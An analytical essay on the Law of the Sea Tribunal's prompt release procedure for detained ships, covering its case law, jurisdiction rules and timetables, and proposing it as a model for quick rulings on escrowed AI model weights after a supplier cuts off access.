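# Prompt release of detained ships at the Law of the Sea Tribunal as a model for fast rulings on escrowed AI model weights

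## Why the law of the sea has a fast procedure for freeing ships

Prompt release is a procedure in the law of the sea for freeing a ship or crew that a foreign State has detained. Typically, a coastal State arrests a foreign ship for illegal fishing and holds it in port. The State that registered the ship can then ask an international court to order its release in return for a financial guarantee. The court rules in about a month and leaves the question of guilt to the coastal State's judges. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty from 1982 (the Convention), sets out the procedure in Article 292. Every application so far has gone to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS, or the Tribunal), which has 21 judges and sits in Hamburg.

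The procedure deals with a problem that can also arise with things other than ships. One State holds something that another State has a claim to, and a full lawsuit over who is right can take years. Equatorial Guinea detained the tanker *Heroic Idun* in 2022. On 27 May 2026, the Marshall Islands, which had registered the ship, got a judgment on whether the arrest was lawful, according to ITLOS's *President Heidar Reports to the Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (2026). The judges awarded compensation for the ship's losses and the harm to its crew, which by then was the only useful remedy they could offer.

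A similar dispute could arise over an AI model. A trained model's weights are the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Suppliers of closed models keep the weights on computers they control and sell access, so a supplier or its government can end that access at short notice. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts how a US export-control directive in June 2026 led the developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users until the controls were lifted. One possible protection is escrow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this as an independent third party holding assets on behalf of two or more contracting parties. In a weight escrow, a neutral custodian would hold the weights and hand them over only if an agreed event, the release trigger, occurred, such as a wrongful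 loss of access (a cutoff). The supplier might well deny that the cutoff was wrongful, and somebody would then have to decide. A State that waited three years for a decision would receive a badly outdated model, and might have gone without protection in the meantime. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) treats the withdrawal of US models as a threat to Britain's ability to protect its networks, because attackers are coming to rely on frontier AI too.

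Nobody appears to have proposed Article 292 as a pattern for fast rulings on escrowed AI model weights. Patell and Guest instead discuss funds or chips that the United States would forfeit if it broke a promise of restraint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closer in that it considers sending a model's weights to licensed bodies in each participating State, but as a way of distributing access. Neither the Convention nor the Tribunal's case law on prompt release deals with AI, so the comparison with detained ships is an argument from analogy. The first step is to establish what problem the procedure solved at sea.

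### The parties and the zone

Most prompt release cases begin in an exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea beyond a State's territorial waters that extends at most 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) from the baselines along its coast. The coastal State has limited rights there, chiefly over natural resources such as fish, oil and wind power. It does not have sovereignty, as the French government's *Glossary* notes. Foreign ships may sail through the zone but need the coastal State's permission to fish in it.

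ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Judgment in the "Camouco" Case (Panama vs. France)* (2000) describes a dispute over the *Camouco*, a fishing vessel registered in Panama and licensed by Panama to catch Patagonian toothfish. Its master was Spanish. In September 1999 a French frigate arrested the vessel in the exclusive economic zone around the Crozet Islands, French islands in the far south of the Indian Ocean, and escorted it to Réunion. Panama was the flag State, meaning the State in which the ship is registered, and France was the detaining State, meaning the State whose authorities hold the ship or crew.

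A court in Réunion confirmed the arrest and set a bond of 20 million French francs for the ship's release. Such a bond is a financial guarantee that replaces the ship as security while the case continues. If the local court later fines the owner, the detaining State collects from the guarantor and doesn't need the ship. The Tribunal ruled only on release and left the merits of the dispute, namely whether the *Camouco* had fished illegally, to the French courts. It reduced the bond to 8 million francs, then about US$1.2 million, and ordered France to release the ship and its master once the owner's side had posted it.

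### What each side gained

States negotiated the Convention between 1973 and 1982, while coastal States were claiming the fish further and further from their shores. The coastal States got most of what they wanted. Under Article 73, as IMCS Network's *Article 73 Handbook* summarises it, a coastal State may board, inspect and arrest foreign ships in its exclusive economic zone and take them to court, as far as necessary to enforce its fisheries laws. This was a serious risk for States with large fleets, because a foreign navy could now stop one of their vessels some 200 miles from land and take it to a port in the navy's own country.

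In exchange, Article 73 requires the coastal State to free an arrested ship and its crew promptly once somebody posts a reasonable bond or other security. The article makes this exchange easier to accept by barring imprisonment for fishing offences in the zone, unless the States concerned have agreed otherwise. The coastal State can therefore normally expect a conviction to bring a fine or the ship itself, and a large enough guarantee can cover both. If prison were the usual penalty, money would be a poor substitute for having the crew in port. Anyone who wants to copy the arrangement for model weights has to ask what the supplier stands to lose on release, and whether money can cover it.

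A duty to release a ship on a "reasonable" bond offers little protection if the detaining State alone decides what is reasonable. The negotiators knew this problem from the rest of the treaty. The American international lawyer Louis Sohn later explained in *Peaceful Settlement of Disputes in Ocean Conflicts* that such a complex text would have lacked stability and predictability if every party had kept the right to interpret it for itself. At the 1976 session of the treaty conference, delegates pointed out that holding a tanker for a long time would be expensive, and that a fisherman would lose a lot if the boat sat in port for a large part of the season. Several delegations wanted the treaty to include a procedure for release as well as the principle, which led to Article 292.

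Coastal States gave up less by accepting this procedure than it may seem. Article 297 of the United Nations Convention lets them refuse binding settlement of disputes over their sovereign rights to the fish in their zones, including how much fish they allow foreigners to catch and on what terms. A flag State that thinks a licensing rule is unlawful may therefore be unable to challenge it in an international court, but it can still get its ship back. The procedure was probably easier for coastal States to accept because it is so narrow. A coastal State that loses under Article 292 must release the ship, but it can continue the prosecution and collect any penalty from the guarantee.

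According to the Tribunal, the remedy is fast both for humanitarian reasons concerning the crew and to avoid unnecessary loss to the shipowner or others affected by the detention. Both reasons applied in the *Camouco* case, though the humanitarian one only mildly. Most of the crew had gone home, a few had stayed to maintain the ship, and the master was under court supervision. The owner and master asked the local court for urgent relief on 22 October 1999, and the court took until 14 December to refuse. Panama applied to the Tribunal the following January and received a judgment 21 days later.

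In the *Monte Confurco* case of 2000, the Tribunal described the aim of prompt release as reconciling the flag State's interest in getting its ship and crew back quickly with the detaining State's interest in having the master appear in its courts and the penalties paid. In *Juno Trader*, four years later, it held that the duty of prompt release includes "elementary considerations of humanity and due process of law". The *Monte Confurco* formula is more useful for designing other procedures because it identifies what the holder of the ship may legitimately insist on. The detaining State has a right to an effective prosecution, but may not use the ship as leverage beyond that.

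### What Article 292 provides

The article has four paragraphs, which in plain words run as follows.

1. The procedure applies when one party to the Convention has detained a ship flying another party's flag and allegedly has not respected the Convention's rules on prompt release against a reasonable security. The two States may agree on any court. If they have not agreed within ten days of the detention, the case can go to a court that the detaining State has already accepted for disputes under the Convention, or to the Tribunal.
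2. Only the flag State may apply, or somebody acting on its behalf.
3. The court must deal with the application without delay, and only with the question of release. Its ruling does not prejudge the case against the ship, its owner or its crew in the detaining State's courts. The detaining State's authorities remain free to release the ship or crew at any time.
4. Once somebody has posted the security that the court has set, the detaining State must promptly comply with the decision on release.

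The treaty requires the court to rule "without delay" but sets no deadline, and the limit of roughly a month comes from the judges' own rules. ITLOS's *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews* explains that if the court finds the flag State's complaint well-founded, it fixes the amount, nature and form of the security itself. It is therefore not limited to approving or rejecting the bond that the detaining State has demanded. Even after the court orders the ship's release, the detaining State may keep it until the money or guarantee is in place.

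Article 292 does not cover every detention. Its first paragraph refers to the Convention's provisions on prompt release, and the ones that clearly qualify concern fisheries (Article 73) and pollution from ships (Articles 220 and 226). Lawyers disagree about whether a flag State can also use the procedure when a detention breaks some other rule of the Convention.

### How often flag States have used it

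Flag States have filed ten prompt release applications since the Tribunal opened in 1996, based on the case labels in ITLOS's *Document search*. Eight led to a judgment, and in six of those the Tribunal ordered release.

| Ship | Flag State and detaining State | Filed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Saiga* | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea | 1997 | Order to release |
| *Camouco* | Panama, France | 2000 | Order to release |
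| *Monte Confurco* | Seychelles, France | 2000 | Order to release |
| *Grand Prince* | Belize, France | 2001 | Judgment: no jurisdiction, because of doubts about the ship's registration |
| *Chaisiri Reefer 2* | Panama, Yemen | 2001 | Discontinued without a judgment |
| *Volga* | Russia, Australia | 2002 | Order to release |
| *Juno Trader* | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea-Bissau | 2004 | Order to release |
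| *Hoshinmaru* | Japan, Russia | 2007 | Order to release |
| *Tomimaru* | Japan, Russia | 2007 | Judgment: nothing left to decide, because Russia had confiscated the ship |
| *Heroic Idun* | Marshall Islands, Equatorial Guinea | 2022 | Discontinued without a judgment |

The Tribunal last gave prompt release judgments on 6 August 2007, in the two Japanese cases. ITLOS's *President Hoffmann's Annual Report to the General Assembly* (2022) relates that the Marshall Islands applied for the release of the *Heroic Idun* on 10 November 2022, but Equatorial Guinea transferred the ship to Nigeria the next day and the application lapsed. ITLOS's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), which run to 28 November, announce no new application. The *Heroic Idun* judgment of May 2026 came from a separate case on the merits. Luxembourg's case against Mexico over the dredger *Zheng He*, which the parties ended in March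 2026, also concerned a detained ship but is not listed as a prompt release case.

It is unclear why the applications stopped. *Prompt release in the United Nations convention* (Tanaka, 2004), written when they were still frequent, linked them to the growth of illegal fishing as stocks ran down, and predicted more conflicts and detentions. If it was right about the detentions, flag States have been dealing with them in some other way. Detaining States may have learned from the early judgments what size of bond the Tribunal would accept, in which case the procedure has been working without anyone having to use it. Flag States and owners may also have decided that applications were not worth the expense, or detaining States may have found ways around the procedure. A list of cases cannot settle this, because it leaves out both ships that left port on a fair bond and ships whose flag State did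 not bother to apply.

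## Who can bring a case, and why the detaining State cannot refuse it

International courts can normally hear a case against a State only if that State has agreed to it, and this is true of most of the Tribunal's work. ITLOS's *A Guide to Proceedings before the International Tribunal* (2016) lists the usual forms of agreement: both States have filed declarations accepting the Tribunal, they have signed a special agreement to bring it a particular dispute, or another treaty names it as the court. A flag State seeking prompt release needs none of these and can file alone. The Tribunal will take the case if four conditions are met.

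### The four conditions

Both States must be parties to the Convention. The United Nations' *Chronological lists of ratifications of, accessions and successions to the Convention* show 172 parties, most recently Cambodia, which joined in February 2026. The United States is still not a party (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so nobody can use Article 292 to free a ship from American custody. A treaty on access to AI models would have a much larger gap in coverage if the United States stayed out, because American companies supply many of the models that other States would want to secure.

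One party's authorities must be holding a ship that flies the other party's flag, or its crew. A crew member can count as detained without being in prison. In ITLOS's *The "Camouco" Case (Panama v. France)* (2000), France and Panama disagreed about whether the ship's master was detained at all. The judges ordered his release because the French authorities had taken his passport and he could not leave Réunion.

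The flag State must also allege that the detaining State has broken a duty to release the ship or crew against a reasonable security. The allegation is enough to open the case, but it has to concern that kind of duty. Panama also complained that France had notified it of the arrest late and incompletely, imposed unlawful criminal measures on the master and violated freedom of navigation. The Tribunal declared these complaints inadmissible, though it remarked that late notice can make it harder for a flag State to apply in time. The flag State can apply even if nobody has posted a bond. France argued that Panama had no case without one, and Guinea had made the same argument in the *Saiga* case of 1997. The Tribunal rejected it both times, because a State can break the duty by refusing a bond, by having no law that provides for one, or by asking too much.

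Finally, ten days must pass from the detention without the two States agreeing on a court. ITLOS's *The M/V "SAIGA" Case (Saint Vincent and the Grenadines v. Guinea)* (1997) shows that the applicant needs to do little to meet this condition. Guinea detained the tanker on 28 October 1997. On 11 November a London law firm, Stephenson Harwood, sent Guinea's foreign minister a fax saying it had authority to sue and asking for immediate release. Guinea did not reply, the firm filed the application two days after the fax, and the Tribunal held that the condition was met.

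Panama's lawyers were more cautious in the *Camouco* case. They wrote to the French foreign ministry on 7 January 2000 and waited ten days for an answer. The Republic of Panama's *The M/V CAMOUCO* (2000) treats that wait as the time limit under Article 292. But the article counts the ten days from the detention, and France had been holding the ship since September, so Panama probably didn't need to wait. The rule gives the detaining State a chance to propose another court, but the State can't block the case by refusing or by ignoring the letter.

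### Consent through ratification

Compulsory jurisdiction is a court's power to hear a case against a State that has not agreed to that particular case. The name is slightly misleading, because the State has consented in general terms. By ratifying the Convention, which includes Article 292, it accepts in advance every prompt release application that another party may later bring against it. *Twenty Years of Prompt Release of Vessels*, an academic article on the procedure, describes this jurisdiction as "residual", meaning that the Tribunal can hear the case when the two States have not agreed on another court.

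A detaining State might still try to avoid a case by invoking one of the Convention's exceptions. States may file declarations that exclude certain disputes from binding settlement, including disputes over military activities and some kinds of fisheries law enforcement. France made a declaration on law enforcement when it ratified the Convention in 1996. Five years later, according to ITLOS's *The "Grand Prince" Case (Belize v. France)* (2001), France argued that the declaration covered Belize's application because the application really challenged its right to confiscate fishing vessels.

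The Tribunal dismissed that case on a different ground and never ruled on the argument, which looks weak. France already had the declaration in place in the *Camouco* case but did not contest jurisdiction there. Almost every arrest for illegal fishing is an act of law enforcement, so if the argument were right, a coastal State could block most prompt release cases by filing one declaration. France also asked the judges to dismiss Belize's application without a hearing, but they refused and kept to the dates already fixed.

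### Shipowners' lawyers acting for a State

*Flags of Convenience before the Law of the Sea Tribunal* (Treves, 2004), written while Treves was a judge there, describes the right to file on a flag State's behalf as a compromise. Some negotiators wanted to let private parties with an interest in a ship sue in their own name. Others wanted to limit disputes under the Convention to States, except in cases about the international seabed. Under the compromise, a private person can run the case if the flag State gives permission.

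Permission to apply on the flag State's behalf must come from a competent authority, such as the foreign minister, the justice minister or the attorney general. The applicant must also certify that the flag State has received a copy of the application and its supporting documents. According to ITLOS's summary of the rules, a State can tell the Tribunal in advance which authorities may authorise applicants, or name a person who already has authority. Treves writes that the Tribunal insists on senior officials because it does not want to proceed on a signature that a higher authority later disowns.

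In the *Saiga* case, the attorney general of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines authorised the country's commissioner for maritime affairs, who authorised Nicholas Howe, a partner at Stephenson Harwood, to act for the State. Howe appeared as its agent, the person who officially represents a State in court. Guinea objected that the firm had no proper authority. The authorisation papers reached the Tribunal on 18 November, five days after the application, and the judges dismissed the objection.

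Panama's foreign ministry gave a similar power on 28 December 1999 to Ramón García Gallardo, a lawyer at the firm SJ Berwin in Brussels. His application shows that the shipowner's interests were at stake. It refers to the owner's lawsuit over the bond and the prosecution of the master in the French courts as "our case". Because the owner had already suffered losses, Panama first asked for the ship's release without a bond. The owner came to Hamburg to give evidence as an expert.

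Authorising a private applicant is a cheap way for a small flag State to protect its ships, because parties to the Convention pay no court fees and a private lawyer does the work. Treves is more critical, arguing that authorisation lets States avoid the responsibility of actively defending their ships while making their flags more attractive to owners. Many of these States run what critics call flags of convenience, registers open to ships that have little connection with the country. Authorised private applicants brought all the toothfish cases up to 2004 except the *Volga*. Russia filed the *Volga* application itself, but the shipowner's lawyers conducted most of the case.

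The arrangement causes trouble when the judges need information about the flag State, because an owner's lawyer may have little contact with the government he formally represents. The flag State's legal position was the central issue in the *Grand Prince* case, and Jean-Pierre Cot, whom France chose as an additional judge, warned that such a lawyer's information about it might be unreliable.

### Late applications and pending appeals

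Even when the Tribunal has jurisdiction, it can reject an application as inadmissible, meaning that a defect prevents the judges from considering it. France raised two objections to admissibility in the *Camouco* case.

France complained that Panama had waited more than three months after the arrest, which was inconsistent with a claim to urgent relief. It argued that this delay had created something close to an estoppel, a bar on going back on one's earlier conduct. Panama answered that Article 292 sets no deadline, and that it had not known for certain how high the bond would be until the local court refused in December to reduce it. It also blamed France for notifying it late. The judges rejected France's objection. They held that the duty to be prompt concerns the release of the ship and does not oblige the flag State to file at any particular time.

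This leaves room to negotiate or to try the local courts first, though waiting can be dangerous. Equatorial Guinea detained the *Heroic Idun* on 12 August 2022, and the application reached the Tribunal ninety days later. According to the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Application for the Prompt Release of a Vessel and Her Crew* (2022), the flag State had been protesting since 16 August, and in October the owners paid about €2 million on assurances that the ship could leave, but it was not allowed to. Equatorial Guinea did not answer a diplomatic note sent at the end of October, and it then handed the ship over to Nigeria before the Tribunal could rule.

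France also objected that an appeal over the *Camouco*'s bond was still pending in Réunion and sought the same result. International law often requires a private party to exhaust local remedies, meaning it must try the courts of the country concerned before a State takes up its claim internationally. France conceded that Article 292 does not strictly require this, and the Tribunal called it "not logical" to read any such requirement into the article. Prompt release exists to free ships from unreasonable bonds set by national courts, and a flag State may apply so soon after the arrest that local appeals are unlikely to have finished. The Tribunal described the procedure as "an independent remedy and not an appeal", so an owner can pursue prompt release and a local appeal at the same time.

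The Marshall Islands applied to the Tribunal without suing in Equatorial Guinea's courts. It explained in its application that, according to local information, the judges were unlikely to act without a signal from the country's vice-president, and a lawsuit might provoke charges against the crew. A rule requiring the flag State to sue there first would have been useless or harmful. It would also be a poor rule for AI models, because a supplier could prolong a case in its home courts.

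### The *Grand Prince* and its missing flag

The French navy arrested the *Grand Prince*, a fishing vessel with a Spanish master, off the Kerguelen Islands in the southern Indian Ocean on 26 December 2000. Belize applied for its release on 21 March 2001. By then a French court had ordered the ship's confiscation, and France argued mainly that this left nothing to release. The Tribunal instead asked whether Belize was the flag State. The papers from Belize were hard to reconcile.

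| Date | Document | What it indicated about the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2000 | Provisional patent of navigation, a temporary registration paper | Valid until 29 December 2000, three days after the arrest |
| 4 January 2001 | Foreign ministry's note to a French embassy | De-registration "effective today", as a penalty for a second reported violation |
| 15 March 2001 | Attorney general's letter authorising the lawyer | The ship had the Belize flag |
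| 26 March 2001 | Ship registry's letter to a French consul | Cancellation was under way, but the registry would await the Tribunal's ruling |
| 30 March 2001 | Ship registry's certificate | Still registered, despite the expired patent, until the case was over |

The majority required Belize to prove that it was the flag State on the day it applied. They read the January note as an unconditional decision that took effect at once. The registry's later statements cited no entry in the register, and the judges thought the claim of continuing registration contained "an element of fiction". The Tribunal held by 12 votes to 9 that it had no jurisdiction. Cot voted with the majority, but the result would have been the same without his vote.

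The nine dissenters objected that France had not challenged the ship's nationality during the proceedings, and that in three earlier cases the Tribunal had not questioned a flag that no party challenged (Caminos, Marotta Rangel and colleagues, 2001, *Dissenting Opinion*). They read the January note as the start of a de-registration that Belize had then suspended, as France's agent acknowledged at the hearing. In the later *Saiga* case on the merits, the Tribunal had accepted a ship's nationality even though its provisional certificate had expired. The dissenters also doubted that Belize had to be the flag State when it applied, rather than when France detained the ship. The rules allowed the judges to ask about the register if they were unsure.

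The majority had considered asking but decided against it because nobody disputed the documents, only their legal effect. This reasoning is not very convincing, since the effect depended on what the register contained, and the two weeks between the hearing and the judgment were enough time to request an extract. The majority was more convincing about what Belize was doing. The registry had written that it wanted to let the owners "represent themselves" before the Tribunal and would decide afterwards whether to delete the ship. Belize seems to have kept the ship registered mainly so that the owners could sue.

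Treves, who voted with the majority, later suggested that the Tribunal's attention to nationality showed a wish to consider, where the law allowed, the background of illegal fishing by ships that kept changing flags. If so, a technical condition was helping to filter out unattractive applicants. That is a risk wherever the right to apply depends on unclear paperwork and the judges have a month to decide. An escrow agreement for model weights could reduce this risk by listing the States entitled to apply.

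### Dependence on the flag State

Having a single possible applicant keeps the cases simple, because the Tribunal does not have to sort out competing claims from an owner, a charterer, an insurer and a crew. In the *Saiga* case, Guinea questioned who owned the tanker, and the Tribunal replied that ownership was not its concern in prompt release proceedings. A government may also decline to support a hopeless or embarrassing application, which could be one reason why only ten have been filed.

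The same discretion can leave people without a remedy. Treves reports that France sent the Seychelles diplomatic notes to discourage it from bringing the *Monte Confurco* case. The Seychelles went ahead, but he also mentions rumours that diplomatic considerations or campaign groups had stopped other cases from reaching the Tribunal. A flag State that strikes a ship off its register to punish the owner may also make the procedure unavailable. The dissenting judges in *Grand Prince* thought this let a State drop its responsibilities along with its rights, when it was supposed to control the ships it had registered.

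Crews are the most exposed to a flag State's refusal to act. The 26 people on the *Heroic Idun* came from India, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Poland. The ship had an owner in the Isle of Man, a Norwegian manager and a Swiss charterer. None of their home States could have applied under Article 292, even after several of the crew had caught malaria in detention. The Marshall Islands, as the flag State, did act for them, but the article did not require it to. A reluctant flag State can avoid most of the work by authorising someone else to apply, but it can also refuse permission. With escrowed weights, hospitals, companies and public agencies that had lost a model would be just as dependent on their government if only it could ask for the model's release.

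## The timetable from application to judgment

The Tribunal issued all eight of its prompt release judgments between 21 and 31 days after the application. Its Rules control only the time after filing, and flag States took between 16 and 298 days to apply, so the ships had been in custody for between five weeks and ten and a half months by the time of judgment.

### The current limits

As ITLOS summarises the Rules, a case goes through six steps.

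1. The Registrar, who heads the Tribunal's administration, sends the application to the detaining State as soon as it arrives. A State can tell the Tribunal in advance which office should receive such papers and how to reach it fastest.
2. The application takes priority over all other cases. If another dispute has produced an urgent request for provisional measures (binding interim orders), the Tribunal must deal with both without delay.
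3. The Tribunal or its President fixes the earliest possible hearing date within 15 days, counting from the first working day after the application arrives.
4. The detaining State may respond in writing, at the latest 96 hours before the hearing.
5. Each side normally has one day at the hearing for its evidence and arguments.
6. The Tribunal reads out its judgment in public within 14 days of the end of the hearing, and the judgment binds both States from that day.

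If a flag State files on a Wednesday and the hearing takes two days, the judgment is due within 30 days. If it files on a Friday, the limit is 32 days, because the count starts on Monday. Japan filed two applications against Russia on Friday 6 July 2007, and the Tribunal decided both on the thirty-first day.

### Why the judges gave themselves more time

The original Rules were tighter. On 15 March 2001 the Tribunal lengthened three of the limits with immediate effect.

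| Step | Rules of 1997 | Since March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Within 10 days of receiving the application | Within 15 days, from the next working day |
| Detaining State's response | At least 24 hours before the hearing | At least 96 hours before the hearing |
| Judgment | Within 10 days of the end of the hearing | Within 14 days of the end of the hearing |

Under the old limits, a case would normally take no more than 22 days, according to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Judgment in the "Camouco" Case* (2000). That case took nearly that long. The judges opened the hearing on the tenth day after Panama applied and gave judgment on the tenth day after the hearing closed.

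The next case had the same timing, which left the judges and the Seychelles' lawyers little time to consider France's response. ITLOS's *The "Monte Confurco" Case (Seychelles v. France), Prompt Release* records that the application arrived on 27 November 2000 and that the President fixed the hearing that same day for 7 and 8 December. France filed its response on 6 December. The judges held their initial deliberations that day, and the Seychelles' lawyers had to address the French arguments in court from the next morning.

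Three months later the judges changed the Rules. ITLOS's *Two Articles of the Rules of the Tribunal Amended* (2001) explains that experience with such cases had shown that the detaining State needed slightly more time to write its response, the applicant to study that response before the hearing, and the judges to finish deliberating and draft the judgment. The Tribunal announced the change on 21 March 2001, the day Belize applied for the release of the *Grand Prince*. That case was the first under the new time limits and took 30 days.

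A detained ship may therefore wait about nine days longer than before, which seems reasonable because the applicant can now read the other side's case. The Tribunal can also rule sooner than the limits require. It decided the *Volga* case in 21 days in December 2002, when it could have taken a month. It has amended its Rules five more times since March 2001, most recently in 2021 (ITLOS, *Basic Texts and Documents*), but these three limits still apply.

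### The *Saiga* by date

Guinean customs boats arrested the *Saiga* on 28 October 1997, the day the Tribunal adopted its Rules. The procedure was two weeks old and had never been used when Saint Vincent and the Grenadines applied on 13 November. The Registrar sent the application to Guinea the same day, and the President set the hearing for 21 November, two days before the deadline.

On 20 November the judges met for initial deliberations without a written response from Guinea. That day Guinea's government wrote that it had had difficulty receiving some of the documents and asked for a postponement. The Tribunal opened the hearing on 21 November as planned, sought the views of both sides and postponed "the continuation of the hearing" until 27 November, according to ITLOS. Because the later session counted as a continuation, the hearing had formally opened in time, even though the real argument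 would start 14 days after the application, four days past the limit.

Guinea faxed its response on 26 November. The Tribunal heard the two sides on the afternoons of 27 and 28 November and gave judgment on 4 December. It used only six of the ten days allowed for the judgment, which made up most of the time lost. The whole case took 21 days, as long as the *Camouco* case, which had no postponement. Guinea kept the ship for another three months after the judgment.

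The 21 judges had only six days to settle their differences, and they split 12 to 9, with the President and Vice-President in the minority. Critics blamed the President, Thomas Mensah, for failing to build a larger majority. Van Dijk, a former legal officer of the Tribunal, defends him in *The first five years of the International Tribunal* (2002), arguing that such divisions are not unusual when judges resolve difficult issues. The *Grand Prince* case supports this view, because the judges had two weeks after that hearing and again split 12 to 9.

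### How long each case took

The table counts detention from the day on which the authorities stopped or boarded the ship.

| Ship | Detained | Application | Judgment | Days before application | Days from application to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Saiga* | 28 Oct 1997 | 13 Nov 1997 | 4 Dec 1997 | 16 | 21 |
| *Camouco* | 28 Sep 1999 | 17 Jan 2000 | 7 Feb 2000 | 111 | 21 |
| *Monte Confurco* | 8 Nov 2000 | 27 Nov 2000 | 18 Dec 2000 | 19 | 21 |
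| *Grand Prince* | 26 Dec 2000 | 21 Mar 2001 | 20 Apr 2001 | 85 | 30 |
| *Chaisiri Reefer 2* | – | 3 Jul 2001 | None (ended 13 Jul 2001) | – | – |
| *Volga* | 7 Feb 2002 | 2 Dec 2002 | 23 Dec 2002 | 298 | 21 |
| *Juno Trader* | 26 Sep 2004 | 18 Nov 2004 | 18 Dec 2004 | 53 | 30 |
| *Hoshinmaru* | 1 Jun 2007 | 6 Jul 2007 | 6 Aug 2007 | 35 | 31 |
| *Tomimaru* | 31 Oct 2006 | 6 Jul 2007 | 6 Aug 2007 | 248 | 31 |
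| *Heroic Idun* | 12 Aug 2022 | 10 Nov 2022 | None (discontinued) | 90 | – |

In the eight cases that reached judgment, about four-fifths of the time between detention and judgment passed before anyone applied to the Tribunal. The time before filing varies widely because the flag State may apply whenever it likes.

Of the 111 days between the *Camouco*'s detention and Panama's application to the Tribunal, the local court took 53 to refuse to lower the bond, and another 34 passed after that refusal. In the *Saiga* case, ITLOS's *Digest of Jurisprudence* (2016) notes that the Guinean authorities had not asked for a bond and Saint Vincent had not offered one, so Saint Vincent's lawyers had no bond to dispute in Guinea and applied to the Tribunal almost at once.

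Cutting a week from the Tribunal's proceedings would therefore have made little difference to most of these ships. If the procedure is copied for model weights, the period between the cutoff and the application deserves at least as much attention. A user State that negotiates with the supplier for three months before applying will have been without the model for four months by the time it gets a ruling.

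### What makes a month enough

The Tribunal's judges are already in office when an application arrives. Only the President has to live in Hamburg, and the other 20 fly in when there is a case. Arbitration is slower to start because the arbitrators have to be appointed first, so the Convention lets the Tribunal order provisional measures, usually within about a month, while an arbitral tribunal is being set up. If an escrow agreement left the choice of judges until after a cutoff, appointing them could easily take up the whole month.

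The application contains most of what the judges need, and the Tribunal's registry supplies model forms for it. The applicant must state when and where the authorities detained the ship, where it is now, who owns and operates it, and what bond the detaining State has demanded. The applicant must also give the ship's tonnage, cargo capacity and other data bearing on its value, so from the first day the judges have figures for setting a security.

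In a prompt release case, each side files one document and then argues orally. In an ordinary case, as ITLOS explains, a State has 90 days to object to the Tribunal's jurisdiction, the other side has up to 60 days to answer, and the objecting State may get another 60 to reply. Objections alone can take seven months. In a prompt release case, the judges hear any objections together with the argument about release and decide both in one judgment.

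The hearing is also short. Under ITLOS's *Guidelines Concerning the Preparation and Presentation of Cases Before the Tribunal* (2025), the judges normally sit from 10.00 to 13.00 and from 15.00 to 18.00, so a side with one day has six hours. It may call witnesses and experts if it names them before the hearing opens, but their evidence counts toward the six hours. That is enough time for an owner to explain what a ship is worth, but it would not be enough to establish, witness by witness, where the ship had been fishing. The procedure works only because the judges don't have to find that out.

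Each State must act through an agent with an address in Hamburg or Berlin, so that papers can reach its representative quickly. A document counts as filed when the Tribunal receives it electronically, provided the paper original follows without unreasonable delay. Under the guidelines, each party should still supply 60 additional copies unless the Registrar decides otherwise.

### The Chamber of Summary Procedure

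The Tribunal also has a smaller bench for quick decisions, the Chamber of Summary Procedure. ITLOS's *Chambers* describes it as a group of five judges and two alternates, formed each year and led by the Tribunal's President. A flag State can ask in its application for this chamber to hear the case. The full Tribunal hears it instead unless the detaining State agrees to the request within five days of receiving notice.

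Under the Tribunal's Statute, which is part of the Convention, the chamber can decide a case by summary procedure only if the parties request it. States that ratified the Convention agreed to have prompt release cases heard by a bench that must represent the world's main legal systems and regions, which the chamber's five judges cannot do as well as the full 21. A government may also be reluctant to give up a bench that includes a judge of its own nationality.

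Van Dijk describes the five-day rule as an attempt to encourage use of the chamber. The attempt appears to have failed, since the full Tribunal gave all eight prompt release judgments and there is no sign that the chamber has ever heard such a case. This is probably because it is hard to get both parties to agree on a chamber, as Van Dijk wrote in 2002. By then, no State had taken a case to the standing chambers of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, in more than fifty years.

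The detaining State has little reason to agree to use the chamber, because it already has the ship and would have to decide within five days whether to help the other side. The flag State also gains little, because the Rules set no shorter deadlines for the chamber. Five judges are easier to bring together than 21, but the full Tribunal has met in time in every case.

The consent rule was a choice, since the same chamber can order provisional measures without the parties' consent when the Tribunal is not in session or too few judges are available. States have therefore accepted that five judges may bind them in an emergency. The parties to an escrow agreement could likewise accept a small panel by naming it when they sign. After a cutoff, the supplier will have as little reason to agree to a faster panel as a State holding a ship.

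### What the speed costs

Late documents have been a problem since the *Saiga* case, in which even the flag State's authorisation arrived after the application. The Tribunal also had to postpone the *Juno Trader* hearing in 2004, after an opening sitting that neither party attended. Once the written stage is over, a party may submit new documents only if the other party consents or the Tribunal allows it. The judges can hardly apply this rule strictly when a government has had less than two weeks to find its files.

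The evidence can also be thin, as it was on the *Grand Prince*'s registration. The clearest recorded sign that the judges found the timetable too short is the 2001 amendment, which gave them more time to deliberate and write. They did not want to extend the timetable much further. P. Chandrasekhara Rao, who was President when the Tribunal changed its Rules, wrote in the *Juno Trader* case that urgency was the "inevitable corollary of the concept of prompt release".

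The short timetable burdens the detaining State more than the flag State, which chooses when to file and can prepare for as long as it likes. Panama applied 111 days after the *Camouco*'s arrest, and France answered in eight days. Even under the current limits, the detaining State has only about eleven days to write its response. This is tolerable in ship cases because the detaining State made the arrest and should already have the file. A company that supplies an AI model would be in a similar position if it had cut off access itself. If its government had ordered the cutoff, the company might have to explain the decision within eleven days without ever having been told the reasons for it.

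## The single question the Tribunal decides, and how much proof it asks for

The Tribunal can rule within a month because Article 292(3) of the Convention limits it to the single question of whether the detaining State has broken a duty to free the ship against a reasonable security. The separation of release from the merits goes back to a 1973 American proposal that would have let owners and operators seek a ship's release "without prejudice to the merits of any case against the vessel". Judge Nelson quoted the proposal in a separate opinion in the Tribunal's *Camouco* case.

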